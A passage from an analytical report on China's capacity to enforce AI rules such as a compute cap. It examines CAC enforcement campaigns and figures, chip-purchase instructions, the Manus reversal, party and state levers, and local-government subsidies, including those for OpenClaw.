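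How long a company keeps complying depends on what compliance costs to maintain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is required to have moderators costing 200,000 yuan a month and faces a 5 million yuan penalty if officials catch it without them. In an ordinary month the chance of punishment is 2%, so the expected loss is 100,000 yuan and the company does without moderators. During a campaign the chance rises to 10% and the expected loss to 500,000 yuan, so the company hires moderators and lets them go when the campaign ends.

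Most of the cost of labelling software, unlike that of moderation, is in building it. Switching it off later saves a firm almost nothing, so even a 2% chance of punishment is enough to make the firm keep it running. A campaign can therefore have a lasting effect on labelling while its effect on moderation fades.

Enforcement through campaigns would work poorly for a compute cap, because a company with a large cluster could complete a forbidden training run between two campaigns. Removing a harmful video late still protects people who haven't seen it yet, but an inspector who arrives after a training run has ended will find a finished model that the company may already have copied.

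### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

The CAC launched a four-month campaign on 30 April 2026, two days after announcing the action against ByteDance. The plan included checks on model registration, safety review and the security of training data, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) adds that the CAC coordinated the campaign with the Ministry of Public Security and other agencies.

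China's four-month crackdown on AI applications had two stages. The first, which MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) describes as governance at the source, targeted problems such as missing model filings, weak safety review and poor labelling. The second targeted misuse of AI, including false news, impersonation and content harmful to children.

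| Action reported by the CAC | Stage one (6 July) | Stage two (2 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Items of content removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts acted against | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and other AI products dealt with | More than 14,000 | More than 2,400 |
| AI goods taken off sale | More than 1,300 | Not reported |
| Open datasets taken down | 9 | Not reported |

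The September figures must cover only the second stage, although news reports such as Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) presented them as the campaign's results. A running total could not have fallen from 6 million items in July to 5.61 million in September. If the two stages do not overlap, the authorities and platforms removed more than 11.6 million items over the whole campaign.

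The 14,000 products in the first stage far outnumber the roughly 2,200 filed models and registered applications that the CAC listed at the end of October, so many unregistered products may have been on the market. But the 14,000 also include agents, which on many platforms are small chatbots that users build with a few instructions, so the comparison does not show how many companies had avoided model filing.

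Most of the examples from the second stage concern users. Some accounts had used AI to rewrite classics such as *Journey to the West* with lurid plots. Others had invented disaster scenes, swapped celebrities' faces into vulgar videos or promoted software that runs fake accounts. Only the last group concerns AI services, whose chatbots had produced sexual material or other content harmful to minors.

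The nine datasets are the item in the campaign's totals most closely related to model training. They show that officials can act against published training material, but not that they can inspect the data a company keeps private.

### What the totals leave out

All these figures count actions, so they are little help in estimating how many violations escaped. During the second stage, the authorities and platforms removed about 94% of forbidden items if Chinese platforms carried 6 million of them, but only 10% if they carried 56 million. The CAC's notices give no estimate of the total, and the offices and platforms that supply the numbers have good reason to make them large.

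A change in the count is also hard to interpret. More removals could mean better detection, more violations or a wider definition of what is forbidden. The campaign's targets included "digital swill", a label for confused, low-quality AI content with "harmful values". Officials and platforms have a lot of room to decide what fits that label. Some of the removed items may have been lawful.

To learn how many services comply, someone would have to test a sample that enforcers had not picked. An outsider could test labelling with only ordinary user accounts. An auditor could draw 400 services at random from the CAC's lists of filed models and registered applications, and ask each for a text, a picture and a video where it offers them. The auditor would then download the results and check each file for the visible label and its metadata for the hidden one. With 400 services, the measured compliance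 rate would usually be within five percentage points of the true rate.

Such a sample would miss unregistered services, which are probably the worst offenders, so the auditor would also need to search app stores and mini-programs. In a second test, the auditor could upload AI videos to the platforms, some with their metadata intact and others with it removed, and count how many each platform flagged. Repeating both tests six months after a campaign would show whether compliance had faded.

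The CAC reported no test of this kind in its July or September notices. Its cases show that some services, including three from ByteDance, broke the labelling rules well after they took effect, but not whether most services now follow the rules.

The campaign did leave some means of enforcement in place. The complaints platform and the app stores' filing checks could continue without a new order from Beijing, and the CAC published its September cases two weeks after the campaign's four months ended. But officials may have investigated those cases during the campaign, so they are weak evidence of how hard the CAC pressed afterward.

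### Rules on dangerous capabilities

China's binding AI rules contain much less about the most dangerous capabilities of advanced models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), existing measures mainly target harmful content and security problems. The table combines that paper's account with Legal 500's.

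| Instrument | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Assessment before launch, mainly of content |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2026) | Binding, without detailed duties for companies | State support for AI, ethics, risk prevention and safety supervision |
| AI ethics review measures (March 2026) | Binding, on a trial basis | Internal ethics committees, with outside review of some high-risk work |
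| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended | 31 risks, including illegal content, discrimination and unreliable service |
| Emergency response guidelines (2025) | Guidance | Incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, updated 2025) | Guidance | Weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, among other risks |
| Industry commitments (2024, updated 2025) | Voluntary | Safety tests before release and throughout a model's life |

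The ethics measures come closest to a binding rule on dangerous capabilities. According to Legal 500, high-risk work that may need outside review includes highly autonomous AI used where safety is critical. This category covers part of the worry about losing control of AI, but it depends on where a system is used, so a general-purpose model that could design a pathogen might never fall under it.

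China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 by a national standards committee and the country's cyber emergency centre, directly addresses the most serious risks. The September 2025 update added preventing loss of control as a principle. The framework has shaped later rules and standards, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the industry commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An updated version in July 2025 called for closer assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication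 and hacking ability but did not publish the evaluations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests were demanding or what the company did about the results.

None of the AI cases that the CAC described in its April, July and September notices involved a penalty for dangerous capabilities. Guidance and voluntary promises carry no fines of their own, so a company that ignored them could be punished only if it also broke a binding law. The absence of penalties therefore doesn't show that companies are complying or that officials would tolerate a dangerous model.

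Officials and companies are paying some attention to the technical side of the problem. Zhang and colleagues report that a government-affiliated research institute tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often a non-expert could get complete attack code from a model. In its July notice the CAC also praised the developer MiniMax for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. But such a filter only stops particular requests, and doesn't set a level of hacking ability above which a company may not train or release a model.

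Zhang and colleagues want China to require evaluations for catastrophic risks and to make frontier safety policies mandatory. In these policies, developers state in advance which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what precautions they will take if a model crosses a set threshold. The CAC could then penalise a company for skipping a test or breaking its own policy, using the summonses, orders and closures it already applies to unlabelled content. A general AI law could supply the legal basis. The national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans. On 31 July 2026 the state planning commission promised to speed up the law, but Legal 500's 2026 guide records no official draft.

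## Direct orders, party organisations and state shareholdings

The penalties the CAC announced in 2026 were mild, and even the largest fine under the Cybersecurity Law would have little effect on a leading AI company. The argument that Beijing controls its companies depends more on powers outside ordinary regulation. The Communist Party has committees inside companies, and the state owns shares in some companies and decides which ones may list on a stock exchange. Officials can also give executives orders without citing any rule, or stop them from leaving the country.

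### Party committees and golden shares

The Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members, and Chinese law obliges companies to support its activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A private company's committee usually has no such right, and spends much of its time on political study, recruitment and passing on the leadership's priorities. Its secretary is often a senior manager of the company.

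There is little public evidence that a Party committee has changed a decision at a private AI company. A committee could still make a forbidden training run harder to hide, because it gives engineers who belong to the Party a way to report the run without going through their managers.

Party ties also give companies influence over the state. Angela Zhang, the legal scholar who considers China's AI rules strategically lenient, told The Wire China in spring 2024 how companies lobby. Some company leaders, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, are Party members, and many take part in national political bodies. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, has submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature. Investors with friends in the ministries also help protect companies.

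A golden share, a tiny state shareholding with special rights, gives officials more definite powers. The CAC or an affiliated fund buys the share and puts a representative on the company's board. The representative mainly oversees content moderation and helps appoint an editor, but can also veto some decisions, including mergers and stock listings. In return, the company can more easily get the licence it needs to show video online. Zhang said that only social media companies, particularly those with short-video apps, had such shareholders at the time, and warned against overstating the representatives' power.

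The state's golden share in ByteDance is in the Chinese subsidiary that holds the company's video licence, which is separate from TikTok. A state representative there could learn a lot about censorship without learning anything about a training run elsewhere in the group. To help enforce a compute cap, the state would need someone with access to chip orders and data-centre bookings across the whole company.

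### Capital and the crackdown of 2020 to 2022

State-owned banks dominate Chinese lending, and regulators can block a company's stock listing. Control over credit probably gives the state less influence over AI developers than control over listings, because young companies raise most of their money by selling shares. Officials can also restrict who buys those shares. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 Beijing was considering making AI companies seek approval before taking American investment, and had already warned Moonshot and ByteDance.

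The best-known use of this power was against Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. The central bank had been tightening its rules on financial technology since 2018, fearing that it would have to rescue a failing company. Ant went ahead with a listing that valued it at about $320 billion, more than any bank in the world. It dropped "Financial" from its name and presented itself to investors as a technology company. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, criticised the regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had halted the listing, two days before trading was due to start. Ma later gave up control.

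The competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021, less than four months after opening its investigation. That is more than 1,800 times the maximum fine under today's Cybersecurity Law. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York that summer against regulators' advice. Within days, the CAC opened a security review and told app stores to remove Didi's app. By the end of the year, Didi had announced that it would leave the New York exchange, and in 2022 the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan.

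These cases are strong evidence that Beijing can act quickly against very large companies, but weaker evidence that it enforces rules steadily. Alibaba's competitors had complained about the company for years while agencies did little. Zhang explains both the delay and the severity by noting that Chinese regulators answer to their superiors rather than to the public. While the leadership favours an industry, an agency that regulates it strictly risks contradicting its superiors. Once the leadership turns against the industry, every agency wants to prove its loyalty and expand its jurisdiction, so enforcement swings from too lax to excessive.

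The crackdown also led to a sharp fall in investment, and new data rules burdened smaller companies most. The largest companies lost only a little market share, so consumers gained few new choices. Regulators became more cautious afterwards. When the games regulator published draft rules in December 2023, the market reacted so badly that other agencies had good reason to hesitate.

Zhang predicted in 2024 that regulators were very unlikely to act aggressively against large AI companies. The public rebuke of ByteDance in April 2026, which came without a fine, fits that prediction. A day earlier, the state planning commission had issued an order against Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus. That order fits the prediction less well, although it concerned foreign ownership rather than harm to users.

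### Instructions on buying Nvidia chips

Officials often instruct companies in meetings or by telephone and publish nothing. Their instructions on Nvidia chips are the best available test of whether AI companies obey, because the companies badly wanted the chips and journalists could partly trace the deliveries.

In the summer of 2025, the US government let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip weakened to meet American export rules. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. The *Financial Times* reported in September that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands, and they told their suppliers to stop work. Nvidia had hoped to sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter, but sold about $50 million.

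President Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 in December 2025. The following May, Nvidia's finance chief said the company had still earned nothing from the chip in China, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Beijing worried about cybersecurity and about its own chip industry. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers if they said how many they needed and why. Analysts interviewed in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

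The first deliveries had arrived by late August. Washington had licensed each company to buy up to about 100,000 H200s, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported from unnamed sources that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

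The biggest buyers therefore seem to have mostly obeyed, even though it hurt them. But obedience only partly explains the outcome for the H200, because the state could also hold those chips at customs without relying on any company's honesty. It would have no such checkpoint for enforcing a ban on training runs that used chips already inside the country.

Three people told the reporters that intermediaries had still got small quantities of chips through by indirect routes. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The rise suggests that the unofficial supply fell well short of demand, but it also makes smuggling more profitable.

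A leak too small to matter for industrial policy could be serious under a compute cap. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as the older H100, so 1,600 smuggled chips could break the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about a week. Those chips would be less than 0.3% of the Hong Kong stockpile, and Chinese chipmakers would lose very few sales to them. The 10,000 chips that Beijing let a single company import would reach the cap in little more than a day.

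Companies can also get computing power without breaking the instructions. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia cards that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices. They can also use H200s in data centres abroad. Import limits only control which chips enter the country, so a compute cap would have to cover everything a company runs, wherever the machines are.

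### Travel limits, exit bans and detention

Officials can put pressure on individuals as well as companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Anyone who still went was to report the trip beforehand and describe it to officials afterwards. Such limits make it harder for skilled people to emigrate or share secrets, but they give officials no information about what a company is training.

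An exit ban stops a named person from leaving China. Border officers enforce it, usually on behalf of another agency. Gordon writes that Beijing routinely imposes such bans on people it may investigate. The person's company can keep running, but its leaders have a strong reason to settle the matter.

Detention is harsher and can leave a company without its head. The investment banker Bao Fan, who had arranged some of China's largest technology mergers, disappeared in February 2023. The company he founded later said he was cooperating with an investigation, and he resigned a year after disappearing. The case shows executives what they could lose, but it offers little evidence on whether fear of detention makes companies follow technical rules. In the Manus affair, an exit ban was more directly connected to a company's conduct.

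### The Manus case

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research with little human help. Its founders started the company in China and launched the agent in March 2025. State media celebrated Manus as the next DeepSeek, according to O’Melveny’s *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

In July 2025 the company announced that it had moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore. It also moved its core staff there and dismantled its Chinese operations. Gordon suggests that it may have moved in response to American rules, which largely bar investment in Chinese AI and restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The Chinese government did not publicly intervene.

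Meta bought Manus on 29 December for more than $2 billion, a figure Fortune (2025) attributed to the *Wall Street Journal*. On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry said it and other departments would assess the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

In March the state planning commission summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who were living in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026) adds that they could still travel within China. A foreign ministry spokesperson denied knowing of any ban.

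On 27 April the commission published a one-sentence order prohibiting the purchase and requiring the parties to undo it, without giving reasons. The order came from the office that administers China's 2021 measures on foreign investment. The law firm O'Melveny says this was the first time officials had used those measures to reverse a completed deal. Export controls and data rules gave officials no power to reverse a change of ownership, and competition law would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published explanation. The investment measures let officials act faster and with much more discretion.

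In *The Meta-Manus deal*, the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) explains that Chinese regulators look at where a company's technology, staff and data came from, so they can reach a business that has moved its head office abroad. Zhou thinks the regulators wanted to keep all three from an American competitor.

Stanciuc's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (2026) reports that Meta had insisted the purchase was legal but did not contest the order. Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* reported that by June Meta had separated the two companies' operations and stopped sharing data with Manus, and that the startup's early Chinese backers were planning to buy it back. They would pay the same $2 billion, although Manus's annualised revenue had grown from $100 million to at least $400 million since Meta bought it.

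Manus told its customers on 11 August that it would leave Meta. It explained in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that regulatory requirements obliged it to delete some data that users had created since the purchase, though they could back it up first. On 1 September Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations. According to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), the founders were back in charge, and the shareholders who had reportedly bought the company back included Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HongShan.

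Beijing reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, a company based in Singapore, eight months after the deal closed at about $2 billion. That is impressive reach, but it may have depended on circumstances that would not always hold. Manus's founders went to Beijing when officials summoned them, Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese companies, and wealthy Chinese investors were willing to buy Manus back. A founder who stayed abroad and a buyer with no business in China would have been harder to pressure.

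The state also acted late. The move to Singapore was public five months before the sale, and the investment measures already required the parties to report certain sensitive deals in advance. But the commerce ministry made no public statement until ten days after the purchase closed. By April, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team. Meta could return the shares and stop using the data, but its engineers would retain what they had learned from the Manus employees.

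The order may deter similar sales, as O'Melveny expects. Gordon thinks it may also persuade founders to set up abroad from the start. That would leave Beijing with less influence over them.

### From power to reliability

Severe powers are useful only if officials learn of a violation. Officials knew where Manus had gone because the company announced it, and Didi's listing was front-page news. If a company trained a model in secret, someone inside would have to report it, and the report would have to pass through officials who might have reasons to hold it back. A Party secretary who is also a manager would be informing on colleagues, and a regulator who had already assured Beijing that all was well would be admitting a mistake.

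Harsher punishment can make this problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forbidden run would earn a company 50 million yuan. If the penalty is 200 million yuan and the chance of punishment is 30%, the expected loss is 60 million, and the company complies. The leadership then raises the penalty to 1 billion yuan and threatens to detain those responsible. Frightened employees hide the evidence, officials who missed the run help them, and the chance of punishment drops to 4%. The expected loss falls to 40 million, so the company can expect to profit from breaking the rule. Concealment might not increase this much, and some people would report a violation because they feared being caught, but a government can't assume that deterrence will rise in proportion to the penalty.

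Unwritten orders are also easy to withdraw. In September 2025 the CAC was telling companies to stop buying one Nvidia chip, and by July 2026 officials were inviting applications to buy a far stronger one. They had sensible economic reasons for the change, and no published rule prevented it. Foreign governments would be as exposed to unannounced changes in an unwritten training limit as they are to changes in the informal side of model filing. The Manus order had a legal basis, but it was one sentence long and gave other companies little guidance on what they were allowed to do.

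Informal orders are most useful in an emergency. If a new training method made a compute cap obsolete, officials could tell companies the same day to stop using the method. A treaty would also need a rule that stayed in force after the emergency had passed and the officials who gave the order had moved to other jobs.

### Whether a few large firms are easier to control

Defenders of the strong claim can answer much of this by pointing out that very few companies train the most advanced models. China's leadership could put a permanent team inside each of perhaps a dozen laboratories, appoint someone to their boards and meet their chief executives every month, without having to watch thousands of app developers. The founders are too famous to disappear easily, and their companies need enough capital, chips and electricity for officials to notice. Washington had approved only ten Chinese companies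 to buy H200s by May 2026. At the unofficial prices of that October, 10,000 of the chips would have cost about 7.5 billion yuan, which few organisations could afford.

This is a good reply, and it removes most of the problem of limited attention, though how much depends on the level of the cap. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's, even 10,000 H200s would need about four months at full speed to reach it, and the dozen laboratories might be the only ones that mattered. At 10²⁴, a cluster of 160 chips could break the cap in about ten weeks. The cluster would cost 120 million yuan at the same prices, which many companies, universities and local governments could afford.

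Universities could also be violators. Procurement records show that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). It is unclear whether Beijing had approved the purchase. The threat of a blocked stock listing would not deter such a university, and its military ties could make a civilian regulator reluctant to inspect it.

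## Local governments as enforcers and backers

A university or company with a few hundred chips would normally deal with provincial, city or district officials rather than a ministry in Beijing. Those officials would have to notice a forbidden training run and report it. The same local government may also have paid part of the computing bill, and may own the building that houses the chips.

### The delegation problem

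Beijing sets the rules on AI, and local officials do much of the work of carrying them out. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the central government (the principal) relies on local officials (the agents) whose work it cannot fully observe and whose interests differ from its own. A city official knows far more about the city's companies than a ministry does, and chooses what to report upwards.

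Beijing tries to control this with targets. Wu describes a system dating from the 1980s in which superiors set goals for local officials and reward or punish them by the results. Superiors check whether an official met a target and mostly ignore how. Growth, investment and jobs are easy to count, but an official who prevented a training run would get little credit because there would be nothing to count.

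Beijing could give local officials a separate target for enforcing a compute cap. Some targets carry a veto, meaning an official who fails one gets no credit for meeting the others. Beijing has used such targets for birth control and social unrest. A veto would make officials pay attention to the cap, but it would also give an official who discovered a violation a strong reason to hide it from Beijing.

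In the 1980s, the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed an account of Chinese policymaking that became known as "fragmented authoritarianism". Ministries and provinces hold the same rank, so neither can simply give the other orders. They bargain, and a policy can change a good deal as it passes down to local governments. Other scholars stress the benefits of local autonomy. Gabriella Montinola and colleagues argued in 1995 that competition between localities had helped China grow, and Sebastian Heilmann showed how Beijing lets localities try out policies before deciding which to spread. AI policy is also decentralized. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, find that much of the responsibility for developing AI falls on local governments, whose interests and abilities vary.

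### When discretion becomes protectionism

Local officials always have some discretion, because no rule covers every case and no office can inspect every company. Discretion becomes local protectionism when officials shield companies from central rules because their area gains from the companies' success. A useful test is whether they would treat a company from another province the same way. An office that inspects hardly anyone may be short of staff, but one that inspects outside companies and leaves the big local employer alone is protecting that employer.

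Much of Wu's evidence on AI concerns local discretion. Shenzhen's 2025 plan aims to get AI phones, headsets and home appliances to market quickly, while the city of Beijing's 2024 plan gives more weight to public services and social stability. Wu thinks Shenzhen's approach risks looser oversight. It may, but the plans show only that the two cities want to spend money on different things.

The courts provide better evidence of protectionism. Local governments control judges' pay, court budgets and judicial appointments, and Wu cites research finding that courts still commonly favour local companies. Wu also contrasts two copyright cases. In a dispute with a Shanghai company, a Shenzhen court gave Tencent, a Shenzhen company, the copyright in an article its software had written. A Beijing court later gave the copyright in an AI-generated picture to the person who had used the model, not to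 the model's developer. But the decisions may be consistent, because Tencent both owned and used its software, and two cases are too few to establish a bias.

### Paying companies to file

Companies first file their models with a provincial CAC office. That office takes instructions from the central CAC but also belongs to the provincial Party committee, which is responsible for the province's economy. Cities and districts pay companies that complete the filing process.

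Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, citing a 2024 notice from Nanshan, the Shenzhen district where Tencent has its head office. Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, has similar rules, which the Chinese technology site Laoyaoba reproduces. Hangzhou's municipal government also offers a reward, and Longgang, another Shenzhen district, has proposed one in draft measures.

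| Local government | Condition | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|
| Nanshan, Shenzhen | Registering an algorithm | 1 million yuan per algorithm |
| Haizhu, Guangzhou | First model filing | 1 million yuan, once |
| Haizhu, Guangzhou | First algorithm filing | 200,000 yuan, once |
| Hangzhou | Model filing | 500,000 yuan, once, based on testing and related costs |
| Longgang, Shenzhen (draft) | Model filing | 500,000 yuan per model, 2 million a year per company |

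These payments can lead companies to file when they otherwise wouldn't. A small developer might expect to spend 400,000 yuan on tests and paperwork. If it sees a 1% chance of a 10 million yuan loss for launching without filing, its expected loss is only 100,000 yuan, so it doesn't file. With a 500,000 yuan reward, it makes money by filing, and the CAC learns that it exists and gets to test its model.

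Some subsidies go to the developer's customers. The Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology gives companies that build on a model filed with the CAC "model vouchers", normally worth up to 1 million yuan a year. A developer that doesn't file therefore loses sales to one that does, even without an inspection.

The same money can weaken scrutiny. Once a city pays for completed filings, its officials have a reason to want many of them. Hangzhou's measures make the city's cyberspace office and economic bureau jointly responsible for the reward. If cyberspace officials later found that a local model gave forbidden answers, they would be criticising a product their own office had helped to reward.

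The division of labour limits this danger, because district governments pay for filings but don't approve them, and the central CAC keeps the national list. The conflict is more serious where provincial offices run the tests themselves, and lawyers who handle filings disagree about how often that happens. Paying per algorithm could also tempt companies to split one system into several entries, but there is little sign of this nationally, since most registered organisations have only one algorithm. Researchers could check whether subsidies lead to easier tests by putting the same questions to filed models from places that pay and places that don't.

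### Local money and political protection

Angela Zhang said that behind every successful Chinese AI company is a local government that provides political protection, according to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*. She told The Wire China that well-connected investors, which can include state-owned funds with strong backing in local governments, give companies "a protective shield".

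"Every" may overstate the case, and the remark is an expert's impression that nobody has tested company by company. Local governments' financial support is easier to document. According to China's State Council, Shenzhen announced a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics in February 2025. It also planned to raise another 4.5 billion yuan that year to cover up to 60% of companies' computing costs, with a limit of 10 million yuan per company. Longgang's draft would cover up to half of a company's computing costs, to a maximum of 20 million yuan.

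Such a subsidy could help pay for a run that a treaty forbids. If Longgang paid half the bill, up to 20 million yuan, a company could buy 40 million yuan of computing. At an assumed price of 15 yuan an hour for a chip like Nvidia's H100, that buys about 2.7 million chip-hours. With the chips running at 40% of full speed, the company could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four times the draft treaty's cap. Quite possibly, no one in the district would know what the cap was.

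On the other hand, subsidies create records. Shenzhen's voucher rules call for audits and site visits, and central inspectors could use applications for computing subsidies to find the largest buyers. A company with something to hide might not apply, but it would then have to pay the full cost of its computing.

### The OpenClaw subsidies

In March 2026 several local governments offered money for OpenClaw while national bodies were warning about its risks. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It lets an AI model operate a user's computer, so a badly configured copy can expose whatever is on the machine.

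Longgang published a ten-point draft plan on 7 March, according to Cheng's *China's OpenClaw push* (2026), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics. Similar drafts followed from Wuxi, Hefei, Changshu, Hangzhou and Nanjing, mostly from districts or high-tech zones, and Cheng counts six within a week. Yicai's *China's Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* gives the terms of two. Longgang would cover 40% of a company's investment in an OpenClaw project, up to 2 million yuan a year, and give three months of free computing to new one-person companies, whose founders rely on AI agents in place of staff. Wuxi's high-tech zone would pay cloud platforms up to 1 million yuan for installing the software free of charge, and up to 5 million yuan for breakthroughs in areas such as intelligent robots. Both drafts were open for public comment.

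The national warnings came within days. On 11 March the National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with a ministry, issued guidance on reducing OpenClaw's security risks, according to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*. The same day, Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report existing copies for security checks and possible removal. The national internet emergency centre and other bodies later published a guide to safe use, according to DoNews' news timeline *openclaw*.

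Longgang kept promoting the software. On 14 March it held an OpenClaw conference with Moonshot, whose engineers installed the program for visitors for free, according to Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*.

It is unclear whether any of the six drafts took effect, and the craze soon faded. Capelouto's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) reported that by September more copies of OpenClaw were running in the United States than in China. A Chinese technology outlet attributed the decline to how hard the software was to use and the cost of the models behind it. On 24 September Tencent announced that it would close QClaw, its own version, three months later, citing a business adjustment (TechWeb, *腾讯版小龙虾QClaw将停止运营*, 2026).

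Local governments continued to support AI after OpenClaw. In June, Bao'an, another Shenzhen district, issued measures to spread AI through industry. In August, Haizhu offered subsidies for the "token economy", the business of selling AI use by the token (Chen, 2026, *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'*). Companies that had completed a model or algorithm filing could claim up to half their spending on running models or improving their training, capped at 1.5 million yuan a year.

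### Defiance or permitted trials?

Nikkei Asia describes local governments scrambling to popularise OpenClaw despite repeated warnings from central agencies, but the timing and scope of those warnings make it harder to see this as defiance. Longgang published its draft before the national guidance of 11 March. Its conference came afterwards, but the notices covered office devices at state bodies, and the guidance was advice to other users on reducing the risks. Neither the notices nor the guidance is known to have forbidden private companies to use the software or districts to subsidise it.

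Beijing also helped spread OpenClaw. A state-backed national computing platform gave each user 10 million free tokens over two weeks and then offered a discount. China Policy concludes that the central authorities were tacitly allowing local trials while remaining cautious about security. Meanwhile, Tencent, Huawei, Moonshot and Zhipu had released versions that used Chinese models and processed data on the user's machine or on servers in China. Nikkei Asia said these versions should ease many of Beijing's worries about data.

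The local officials' motives also fit this reading better. An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that many of the moves were "simply following the trend", and that officials had to keep talking about AI or they might "appear to lag behind". She was trying to please her superiors, and the leadership had put AI at the top of its agenda. Cheng adds that districts had begun to compete over how many agents they could get running and how much computing the agents used. The cities of Beijing and Shanghai offered no OpenClaw subsidies during this period.

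The evidence therefore suggests that the trials were permitted, so the episode is a poor guide to whether a district would ignore a clear ban. It is more useful as evidence about timing, because Longgang and Wuxi had subsidies ready before the national vulnerability database published its guidance. If districts reacted as quickly to a new training method, they might promise money for larger clusters before Beijing decided to restrict the method. Officials would then have to withdraw funding that local companies were already counting on, which is much harder than refusing it at the start.

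### Wu's comparison with the United States

Wu argues against contrasting democracy with autocracy because local variation and industry influence are making Chinese and American AI governance more alike. Wu calls this mix of central, local and industry regulation "techno-federalism". The two countries reached it from opposite directions. The US government long left technology to the market and now intervenes more for national security reasons, although states and companies still do much of the regulating. The Chinese government began with tighter central control and has left more to local governments.

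Companies influence both systems in the same way. An American company can lobby a friendly state legislature, and a Chinese company can ally itself with a city that wants its jobs and taxes. Either can exploit differences in rules between places. Governments also depend on companies for technical work they cannot do themselves.

Local governments' role depends on what the state is regulating. Wu counts about 50 Chinese companies developing AI models, and local authorities have wide discretion over them. Beijing intervenes much more in chips, but it still relies on private companies to meet its goals and get around American export controls. Local governments are most involved in data centres, because these need land, power and financing.

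Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, also reject the view that China's system is purely top-down. They find that central and local governments both collaborate with AI companies. If so, a city that is lenient with these companies is often doing what Beijing wants, and local protectionism explains less of the leniency than it appears to.

But even with a similar mix of regulators, China and the United States can differ in which one wins a disagreement. Wu accepts that the Party's Central Committee can review, suspend or change any local experiment, while the American constitution bars Washington from ordering states to enforce a federal programme. In Wu's view, Beijing always had the authority to control local governments but lacked the capacity to do it well. That fits the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, when Beijing acted fast but not steadily.

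### When Beijing takes over

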